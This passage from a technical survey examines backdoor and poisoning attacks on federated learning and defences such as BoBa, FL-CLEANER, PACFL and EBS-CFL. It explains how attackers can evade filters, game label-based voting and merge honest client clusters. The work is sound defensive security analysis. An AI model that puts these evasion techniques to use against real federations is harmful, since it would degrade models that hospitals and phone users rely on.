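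where $\mathbf 1[y=c]$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Only the true class gets a negative factor, so gradient descent raises its weights and lowers the others (when $h_k$ is positive). Now add up the gradients for class $c$ over all $k$ and average over the client's examples. If the inputs add up to about the same total $s$ on every example, the result is

$$g_c\approx s(\bar p_c-q_c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_c\approx\bar p_c-\frac{g_c}{s}$$

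where $\bar p_c$ is the average predicted probability and $q_c$ the share of the client's examples with label $c$.

For example, suppose there are three classes, an untrained model gives each a probability of 1/3, and $s=6$. A client with six examples of A, three of B and one of C produces the sums −1.6, 0.2 and 1.4. Dividing these by 6 and subtracting the results from 1/3 gives the correct shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. BoBa needs only a yes or no for each class, so with a threshold of 0.2, the client counts as holding A and B but not C.

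The estimate gets harder as the model improves, because once the model predicts every label correctly and confidently, $\bar p_c$ equals $q_c$ and the gradient vanishes whatever data the client holds. The derivation also covers only a single gradient, whereas BoBa's clients train for five epochs with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. In the first version, Wang, Shi and colleagues still found that every inferred yes-or-no entry was correct on three image datasets, except at the lowest level of skew tested, where 89% to 96% were correct. Mistakes there matter less because the clients' data are nearly alike.

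BoBa still depends on the update, because its label estimate summarizes the update's last layer. DeepSight also infers label frequencies from the output layer, but BoBa discards the rest of the update when forming groups. This removes most of the noise from millions of other parameters, and also any sign of differences other than labels. For example, BoBa could not distinguish two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners.

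### Overlapping groups and votes

BoBa forms one group per class and first puts each client in the group of every class it holds. It then limits the size of each group to the number of clients that hold the rarest class, and the number of groups each client can be in to the average number of classes per client. While a group is too large, the server removes the member that belongs to the most groups, and while a client is in too many groups, the server removes it from the largest of them.

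Suppose client 1 holds classes A and B, client 2 holds A and C, client 3 holds B and C, and client 4 holds all three. Three clients hold each class, so each group may have three members. The average client holds 2.25 classes, so client 4 must leave one group, say the one for A. Every client is then in two groups. Wang, Shi and colleagues show a result with twelve clients and ten classes in which every client is in exactly five groups and each group has five to seven members.

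The size limit is a problem when a label is rare. If only two clients in a round hold some class, every group shrinks to two members. Each member's nearest neighbour is then the other one, however different they are, so the resulting votes carry no information.

In the revised version, each client gives one vote per group to the member whose update has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The server totals the votes $K_i$ over all groups and gives client $i$ the weight

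$$T_i=\frac{e^{K_i}}{\sum_j e^{K_j}}$$

It scales every update to the same length before taking the weighted sum, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging its update, whichever group it is in.

### Attack success rates

The revised experiments used 50 clients, of which the server selected ten in each of 60 rounds. Between 0 and 50% of the selected clients were malicious, at random, with an average of 25%. There were six backdoor attacks:

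- BadNet trains on images with a trigger and makes no effort to hide.
- Alternate switches between learning the backdoor and staying close to honest updates.
- DBA splits the trigger among several attackers.
- In Sybil, the attackers all send copies of one malicious update.
- Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients are unlikely to overwrite.
- IBA is designed to make the backdoor hard to remove.

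The table gives the highest success rate (%) among the first four attacks. Sentiment-140 is a dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative. MESAS checks updates with several statistics in turn, FreqFed analyses the frequency components of updates, and AGSD keeps a record of each client's behaviour across rounds.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sentiment-140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
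| None (plain mean) | 49.4 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Krum | 66.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 23.2 | 91.5 | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| MESAS | 70.0 | 55.7 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| FreqFed | 31.7 | 47.0 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| AGSD | 45.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| BoBa | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Neurotoxin and IBA did no better against BoBa, with success rates of 0.3% and 0.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.7% and 0.3% on Sentiment-140. Several of these rates exceed the 0.1% limit claimed in the abstract, but they are far below the other defences' worst results. Some of the attacks were weak even without a defence. DBA's undefended success rate on MNIST was only 2.0%, so stopping it there is little evidence that BoBa works.

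On Fashion-MNIST, the Alternate attack succeeded 91.5% of the time against FLTrust, which relies on trusted data, compared with 66.7% against the plain mean. A clean dataset evidently doesn't protect a server against an attacker that also behaves well on clean data.

BoBa's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to the plain mean's. Without attackers, BoBa reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and the plain mean reached 71.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, BoBa reached 90.2% and the plain mean 91.1%. These results rule out severe damage but are little help in judging how many honest clients lost their influence. The clients' labels overlapped, with five to seven of the ten classes per client in the revised version's illustration of the data, so the model could largely learn from some clients what it would have learned from others.

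Wang, Shi and colleagues also varied the skew from none to the maximum and found no clear effect on attack success. To create the skew, they sorted a share of the records by label, cut them into 1,000 blocks and gave each client 20 blocks. If they assigned the blocks at random, a client would hold about nine of the ten labels even at maximum skew. The test may therefore not have included clients with only one or two labels, which an outlier filter is most likely to reject.

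### What the grouping contributes

The voting rule can suppress attackers even when they share a group with honest clients. Suppose a group has three honest members and two attackers that send identical updates. The attackers vote for each other, so each gets one vote. The first two honest clients also vote for each other, and the third votes for the first. If the same five clients share five groups, the totals are as follows.

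| Client | Votes | Weight if proportional to votes | BoBa's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 10 | 40% | 98.0% |
| Honest 2 | 5 | 20% | 0.7% |
| Honest 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.004% |
| Two attackers together | 10 | 40% | 1.3% |

Together, the attackers collect as many votes as the most popular honest client, but they have almost no influence because the exponential turns a lead of five votes into a factor of 148. The second honest client loses its influence for the same reason. In this example the server trains almost entirely on one client, and accurate grouping plays no part in the attack's failure.

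Neither version of the paper separates these effects. The first version comes closest, by adding BoBa to three detectors that compare clients by their weights, by their internal representations of data, or by both. Attack success fell in every case. Accuracy rose for the two detectors that use weights and fell for the one that uses representations alone. BoBa therefore helps existing detectors, but adding it introduces label-based groups, overlap and voting all at once. A test of the clustering signal alone would keep the overlapping groups and the votes, but form the groups by weights, by loss or at random instead of by label. Without such a test, the criticism of weight-based clustering is still plausible, but BoBa's own experiments do not measure it.

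### An attacker that claims every label

Because the label estimate comes from the update, an attacker can manipulate it. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested attackers that appear to hold every class so that they can join more groups and gain more votes, and assumed that this deception always works. In the revised version, the backdoor's success rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.015% for the ordinary Alternate attack, and the server did not select the attackers more often. The limit on groups per client explains the result. Client 4 in the earlier example held all three classes but was placed in two groups, like every other client.

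Instead of claiming every label, an attacker could do better by claiming only the rarest, so that it faces fewer honest clients, or by copying a particular victim's label mix. Attackers could also concentrate their votes, which the identical updates in the Sybil attack split evenly. Two attackers that placed their updates on either side of a third's would both vote for the third. Wang, Shi and colleagues concede that the defence may weaken if attackers imitate diverse distributions, and they leave other adaptive attacks to future work. BoBa also needs an honest majority. Detection remained reliable below 50% malicious clients in the revised version and below 30% in the first, and it got worse quickly once attackers exceeded half.

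### Reconstruction errors in FL-CLEANER

*FL-CLEANER*, by Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, addresses non-IID data with a measure on which all honest clients should score alike, whatever their data, so that one honest cluster is enough. BoBa instead groups honest clients by their data.

The measure uses activation maps, the outputs of a network's layers for a given input. Before federated training starts, the server trains its own copy of the model on a small set of labelled images, often only 250. (The paper calls this a "trigger set", which is unrelated to a backdoor's trigger.) After ten warm-up epochs, the server records the activation maps from the next ten, subtracts their geometric median and rescales the results. It then trains an autoencoder on these maps and the images' labels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, with larger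 errors on unfamiliar inputs.

In each round, the server runs every client's model on the same images, subtracts the clients' geometric median from the activation maps and records the autoencoder's reconstruction error for each client. It then accepts clients in order from the lowest error, stopping when the gap to the next error exceeds 30% of the full range of errors. It treats every client beyond that gap as malicious.

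Suppose the errors are 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.020, 0.100 and 0.110. The range is 0.1, so the largest permitted gap is 0.03. The gap between 0.020 and 0.100 is 0.08, so the server rejects the last two clients. If all clients are honest and their errors are spread fairly evenly, there is no large gap and the server accepts every client. Earlier autoencoder defences rejected every client with an above-average error, which removed almost half the clients even when there was no attack.

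The rule needs a reasonable number of clients. With four clients, the three gaps between their errors add up to the whole range, so the largest gap is at least a third of the range, and the server always rejects at least one client unless all the errors are equal. A decoy can also widen the range. If a third attacker in the example produces an error of 0.5, the permitted gap grows to 0.147 and the server accepts the attackers at 0.100 and 0.110. Rescaling the activation maps limits how much a decoy can widen the range but does not prevent this attack.

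Ben Ghali and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and selected half of the clients in each round. In one of the two data splits, each client held only two classes and the amounts of data varied widely. This split was a harder test of label skew than most of the experiments on loss clustering or BoBa. Attackers reversed signs, added noise, sent a constant or multiplied their weights by ten. The server caught every attacker in every scenario. It rejected no honest clients during attacks and fewer than 1% when there were no attacks.

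The backdoor tests used only the milder split, because the attackers struggled to insert a backdoor when each client held two classes. The table shows attack success and ordinary accuracy as percentages.

| Dataset and attack | No defence: success | No defence: accuracy | FLAME: success | FLAME: accuracy | FL-CLEANER: success | FL-CLEANER: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DBA | 95.4 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 95.0 |
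| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DBA | 6.1 | 65.8 | 9.1 | 42.1 | 0.2 | 67.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100.0 | 59.6 | 23.4 | 54.1 | 0.3 | 69.1 |

FLAME's low accuracy is consistent with its discarding many honest clients. But these backdoors were not very stealthy. DBA succeeded on MNIST only by reducing the undefended model's accuracy to 21.2%, and such a damaging attack should be easier to detect. The other DBA attack and the first Neurotoxin attack barely worked even without a defence.

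### The costs in data and privacy

FL-CLEANER needs about 250 trusted images against untargeted attacks and 500 against backdoors, far fewer than the loss-clustering experiments used. Ben Ghali and colleagues drew these images at random from the test set, so the server probably had examples of every class. They did not publish tests of how the size or content of the trusted set affects the results. If the set lacked some labels, the autoencoder might poorly reconstruct the activation maps of clients that hold them, and the problem of missing labels would return.

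Whether a server can get such data depends on the application. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a provider first trains an image model on clean data and then lets clients fine-tune it. The provider can easily keep back 100 images per class, 1,000 in all, and these cover the classes of the task. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that requiring clean data on the server limits practical use, and that the distribution of such data usually differs from that of the data on clients' devices. Hospitals, for example, may form a federation because no single institution has examples of every disease.

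BoBa can work without trusted data. The first version used a few labelled examples to compare the models' internal representations, but attack success stayed low even when the server had none. The computation time is also manageable. With 200 clients on MNIST, a round took 0.052 seconds on average, compared with 0.023 seconds for plain averaging.

BoBa lets the server learn roughly which labels each client holds. This may reveal which diseases a hospital treats, or which words or emoji a phone's owner uses. A server could make the same estimate without BoBa, which asks clients for nothing new, but BoBa makes the estimate a routine part of training. BoBa also can't work with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the sum of all updates. Loss clustering and FL-CLEANER also have to inspect each client's model separately.

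Clients could supply the missing test data themselves. In FedGuard, an earlier defence that Ben Ghali and colleagues describe, each client trains a small generative model on its own data and sends part of the model to the server, which uses it to produce artificial test examples. These cover labels the server has never seen. However, this method requires more data and computing power from each client, and the generative model can leak information about its training records, including whether a particular record was used.

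## Attack studies aimed at the clustering step

An adversary can attack the clustering step by causing honest clients with different data to be grouped together. Those clients then train a model that suits none of them, and removing the attackers afterwards does not fix it. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) caused such mergers in two clustered schemes, FL+HC and PACFL, and harmed up to 54% of clients.

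### How FL+HC and PACFL group clients

Neither scheme is a defence. Both aim to cope with non-IID data by giving each group of similar clients its own model.

Briggs, Fan and Andras (2020) introduced FL+HC in *Federated learning with hierarchical clustering of local updates to improve training*. The clients first train one joint model for a few rounds. Every client then trains that model briefly on its own data, and the server runs hierarchical clustering on the updates with a preset distance limit. After that, each group trains separately with plain averaging, and clients are not regrouped. Briggs and colleagues preferred hierarchical clustering to methods such as DBSCAN partly because it assigns every client to a group instead of labelling some as noise. This is sensible when all clients are honest, but it means the server never sets a suspicious client aside.

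*Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles* (Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues, 2022) presents PACFL, which groups clients before training starts, using their data instead of their updates. Each client finds the few directions that best summarise its examples and sends two to five of these "principal vectors" to the server. The server measures the angles between different clients' vectors and runs hierarchical clustering on the angles.

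The measure can be either the smallest angle between two clients' directions or the sum of the angles between corresponding directions. Suppose one client sends $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and another sends $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The smallest angle is 0°, which makes the clients look identical, while the sum is 90°. Vahidian and colleagues found that both versions work in practice but consider the sum more rigorous.

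The PACFL paper's measurements suggest that the angle mostly reflects what images look like. CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, is only 6.13° from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. SVHN is 64.86° from USPS, a set of scanned handwritten digits, although the two have the same ten labels. The published method also leaves labels out of the calculation. A client that flips its labels therefore sends the same vectors as an honest client with the same images, and PACFL groups the two together without the attacker having to falsify its vectors. FL+HC has a better chance of separating them because flipped labels change the update.

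In both schemes, the server has to trust the vectors or update that each client sends for grouping, because it cannot check that they came from the data the client will train on later. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (October 2026) adapts PACFL's measure to group wireless devices and warns that the vectors leak information about clients' data.

### Merging honest groups

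The attacks of Vo and colleagues, Cluster-U-M and Cluster-U-D, exploit two properties of clustered training. First, every client's submission affects where the boundaries between groups fall, so a few false submissions can group together honest clients that have different data. Second, clients with different data tend to pull a shared model in different directions, which is known as client drift. The attacks widen the gap between each client's optimum and its group's average. They require no knowledge of the honest clients or any server defence.

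A merger does harm even if the attackers do nothing afterward. In the earlier example of two clients whose data average 2 and 12, sharing one model raised each client's loss from 1 to 26. Merging also weakens the guarantee of any robust rule the server applies inside the combined group.

The attacks harmed up to 54% of clients and reduced accuracy by up to 48%, though these maxima need not come from the same run. With only 0.1% of clients compromised, the attacks harmed about 4%, or roughly 40 clients for each compromised one. This damage would be easy to miss in the average accuracy over all clients, which would fall by only about 2% even if each harmed client suffered the maximum loss of 48%.

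Vo and colleagues also added FLTrust or FLAME to FL+HC. The attacks still harmed up to 38% of clients, with accuracy losses of 18% to 38%. The 54% is the maximum over both schemes, so its difference from 38% does not measure how much the defences helped. One likely reason the attacks still worked is that both defences evaluate updates but leave the groups unchanged. When a group merges two honest populations, FLTrust's trusted update can point towards the optimum of at most one. FLAME keeps a majority cluster, so it may discard the smaller population's updates and leave those clients with a model trained on other data.

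Work outside federated learning supports the idea that a few points can merge whole clusters. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sonic*, studied attackers who control a small part of a dataset and know which clustering algorithm will process it. In their illustration, HDBSCAN finds three clusters in clean data, but altering two points makes it merge two of the clusters. The altered data also misled clustering algorithms other than the one used to design the attack, so keeping the choice of algorithm secret may offer little protection. The study clustered images and documents rather than client updates, and it did not measure how merging clusters affects a trained model.

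### False reports of group membership

In some schemes the server asks clients which group they belong to, so an attacker can misreport its group without having to influence the clustering. Ngoh, Pal Majumder and Lingjie (2024), in *Robust clustered federated learning against malicious agents*, consider attackers that do this and also alter their updates. They prove that plain averaging within each group does not converge under attack. Their remedy, Coordinate-wise Median Clustered (CMC), takes the median of each parameter within a group, much like the loss-based method of Tao, Yang and Kulkarni.

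IFCA is exposed to false reports because only the client can compute its losses. PACFL's server works out the groups itself, but PACFL is also exposed because, in later rounds of the published algorithm, each client tells the server which group it is in. The server could ignore false claims if it kept its own list. FL+HC's server assigns the groups, so an attacker has to influence the clustering instead.

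A median limits what a false member can do but does not reveal it, and the smallest-cluster condition from the loss-based proofs still applies.

### Collusion within a group

Attackers collude when they coordinate to do more damage or to get past defences built for independent attackers. *Power to the Clients* (2025) gives the example of a group of attackers larger than a robust rule can withstand. It also introduces "dictator clients", which try to preserve their own contribution to the model while erasing every other client's. A dictator does not need to lower overall accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone may not reveal one.

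Colluding attackers need a majority in only one group, and random client selection makes that majority easier to get. Suppose a group has 18 honest clients and ten attackers, and the server picks seven members at random each round. Attackers make up a majority of the selected clients in 18% of rounds, and the chance that this happens at least once in 20 rounds is 98%. A trimmed mean or median fails in such a round even if the group as a whole satisfies the condition for robustness.

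Colluders can also succeed without a majority. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes CollaPois, an attack that exploits differences between honest clients to plant a backdoor. With 0.5% of clients compromised, it evaded several robust training methods, including some that give each client a personalised model.

How much a backdoor spreads depends partly on whether the server separates the affected clients in time. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests this with groups of clients whose data contained a backdoor feature. Their method, EMD-CFL, groups clients by how a network represents their data. CFL is the recursive splitting method of Sattler and colleagues, and FedEM mixes several models for each client instead of assigning it to one group. The table shows per cent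 accuracy on clean inputs and on inputs with the backdoor feature. Lower accuracy on the backdoor inputs means the backdoor did more harm. The Rand score measures how closely the clusters match the true groups.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, backdoor | MNIST, Rand score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, backdoor | CIFAR-10, Rand score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 98.37 | 98.27 | 1.00 | 97.89 | 97.63 | 1.00 |
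| EMD-CFL | 98.40 | 98.30 | 1.00 | 97.84 | 97.73 | 1.00 |
| IFCA | 98.54 | 98.15 | 0.55 | 97.62 | 77.69 | 0.53 |
| CFL | 98.43 | 95.98 | 0.46 | 92.37 | 39.94 | 0.00 |
| FedEM | 97.60 | 80.09 | – | 96.55 | 57.81 | – |

On CIFAR-10, IFCA's accuracy on clean inputs was almost the same as with the true groups, but the backdoor lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that several methods separate the affected clients only later in training, after the other clients have picked up some sensitivity to the feature. IFCA's Rand scores on the two datasets were nearly equal although the harm was very different, so an overall score for the grouping is a poor guide to how well it contains a backdoor. The affected clients did not try to disguise their group, so the test measures the harm from slow or wrong grouping, not how EMD-CFL would fare against an attack on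 its clustering.

### Attacks designed for a particular filter

Many of the defences in earlier sections did well against attacks that were not designed specifically to defeat them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, examined recent robust rules that clip or filter updates, as FLAME does. They found that an attacker can break such a rule by getting malicious updates past the clipping or filtering, and that attacks designed to do this succeed. Good results against standard attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an adversary who knows how it works.

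With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.67% accuracy under the attack on its projection described earlier, compared with 97.78% to 98.32% on MNIST under three standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who designed EnCAgg, say the drop was modest because an attacker has to stay close to honest clients in the projected space, which weakens the attack. Accuracy held steady at small clustering radii, but larger radii let in more malicious gradients and lowered it, especially when there were many attackers. BoBa also withstood an attack on its grouping, in which attackers claimed every label, but that was a fairly weak strategy.

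Filtering by loss can miss an attacker even when the groups are correct. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) points out that a client that flips the labels of one class can have the same average loss as an honest client if it has more data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. An honest client with little data has a loss of 0.5 on each. The attacker's model has a loss of 0.2 on nine classes and 3.2 on the class it flipped, which also averages 0.5. Clustering by average loss would put these two clients together. Comparing losses class by class would expose the attacker, but the server or another client would need correctly labelled examples of the flipped class.

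### Defences that use a reference for each group

*EBS-CFL* compares each client's gradient with a reference that the server holds for that client's cluster. It discards gradients that are negatively correlated with the reference and takes a weighted average of the rest. For example, with a reference along $(1,0)$, it discards a gradient along $(-1,0)$ and keeps one along $(0.8,0.6)$, whose cosine similarity to the reference is 0.8. Since the comparison does not depend on the other members, attackers gain nothing from being a majority in the cluster.

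The method does this without letting the server see individual gradients or learn which cluster a client belongs to. Clients may want to hide their cluster because it reveals something about their data. The server also checks that each client has encoded its gradient correctly, which prevents malformed submissions, but a correctly encoded gradient can still be malicious.

The main assumption is that the server has a trustworthy reference for every cluster. This is harder to obtain than one trusted dataset for the whole federation, because the server needs to know something about each kind of data, including the rare ones. An honest client that joins the wrong cluster may send a gradient that opposes the reference. For example, clients with optima of 2 and 12 pull a model at 7 in opposite directions. The filter then excludes the honest client to protect the cluster. If the clustering wrongly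 puts two honest populations in one cluster, a single reference cannot represent both.

Hiding the clusters adds to each client's workload. Communication grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters, and computation grows roughly with the square of that number. With five clusters instead of one, each client sends about five times as much data and does about 25 times as much computation.

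CMC needs no reference but requires an honest majority in each group, while EnCAgg relies on its known honest clients instead. None of these three methods checks whether the server has merged honest clients that belong in separate groups, which is the weakness Vo and colleagues exploited.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Most of the experiments in earlier sections assumed that between 10% and 60% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such figures are unrealistic for large services. Several of them worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train word predictions for its Gboard keyboard. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million malicious phones. The researchers put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only falsify a device's data,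 and 0.01% for attackers who break into the device and alter its updates.

Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of avoiding detection and keeping the malicious code compatible with the app. An adversary with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no server-side defence would help. These limits also assume the service can keep out fake accounts.

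At realistic rates of compromise, attacks on a single global model did limited damage even with plain averaging. When 0.1% of clients falsified their data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST and from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. When 0.01% altered their updates, accuracy fell to 73.4% on FEMNIST and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. Existing robust aggregation rules mostly kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point, even with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple measures, such as clipping updates and limiting how much data each client contributes, are enough.

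Clustering weakens this reassurance in two ways. First, a small share of all clients can be a large share of one group. If attackers make up a fraction $\alpha$ of all clients and join a group whose honest members make up a fraction $p$, their share of the group is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+p}$$

With $\alpha=0.1\%$, this share is 1% for a group with a tenth of all clients, 9% for a hundredth and 50% for a thousandth. Realistic attackers could therefore dominate only very small groups. But Vo and colleagues' attacks did not need a majority across the federation, and they harmed about 4% of clients at the same $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.1% is at the practical limit for falsified data and ten times the limit for altered updates.

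Second, rare attackers normally miss most training rounds. If a server picks 50 clients at random each round and 0.1% of all clients are compromised, only about one round in 20 includes an attacker. But FL+HC includes every client in its single clustering round, so every attacker can influence the groups, which then stay fixed.

FL+HC probably could not run on a service of that size, because its clustering time grows with the cube of the number of clients, to roughly $10^{18}$ steps for a million clients. Briggs and colleagues tested it with 100 clients on MNIST and 367 on FEMNIST, too few for an attacker share of 0.1%, which requires at least 1,000 clients.

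Small federations of banks or hospitals differ because they have only two to 100 members, so one compromised member is at least 1% of the total, and often far more. The risk therefore depends on how likely any member is to be compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found that falsified data had no effect in this setting, even with plain averaging. Their tests used one global model and untargeted attacks, so they do not cover backdoors or the merging of groups.

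The damage from attacks on clustering has been measured in experiments, which don't show whether anyone has attacked a deployed service this way. In 2021, plain averaging was the only rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues found in production, so few if any services would then have had a clustering step to attack. An operator might also fail to recognise an attack. If an attacker holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could reach 85%, the operator has no benchmark to reveal the gap and may assume that 80% is the best the data allow.
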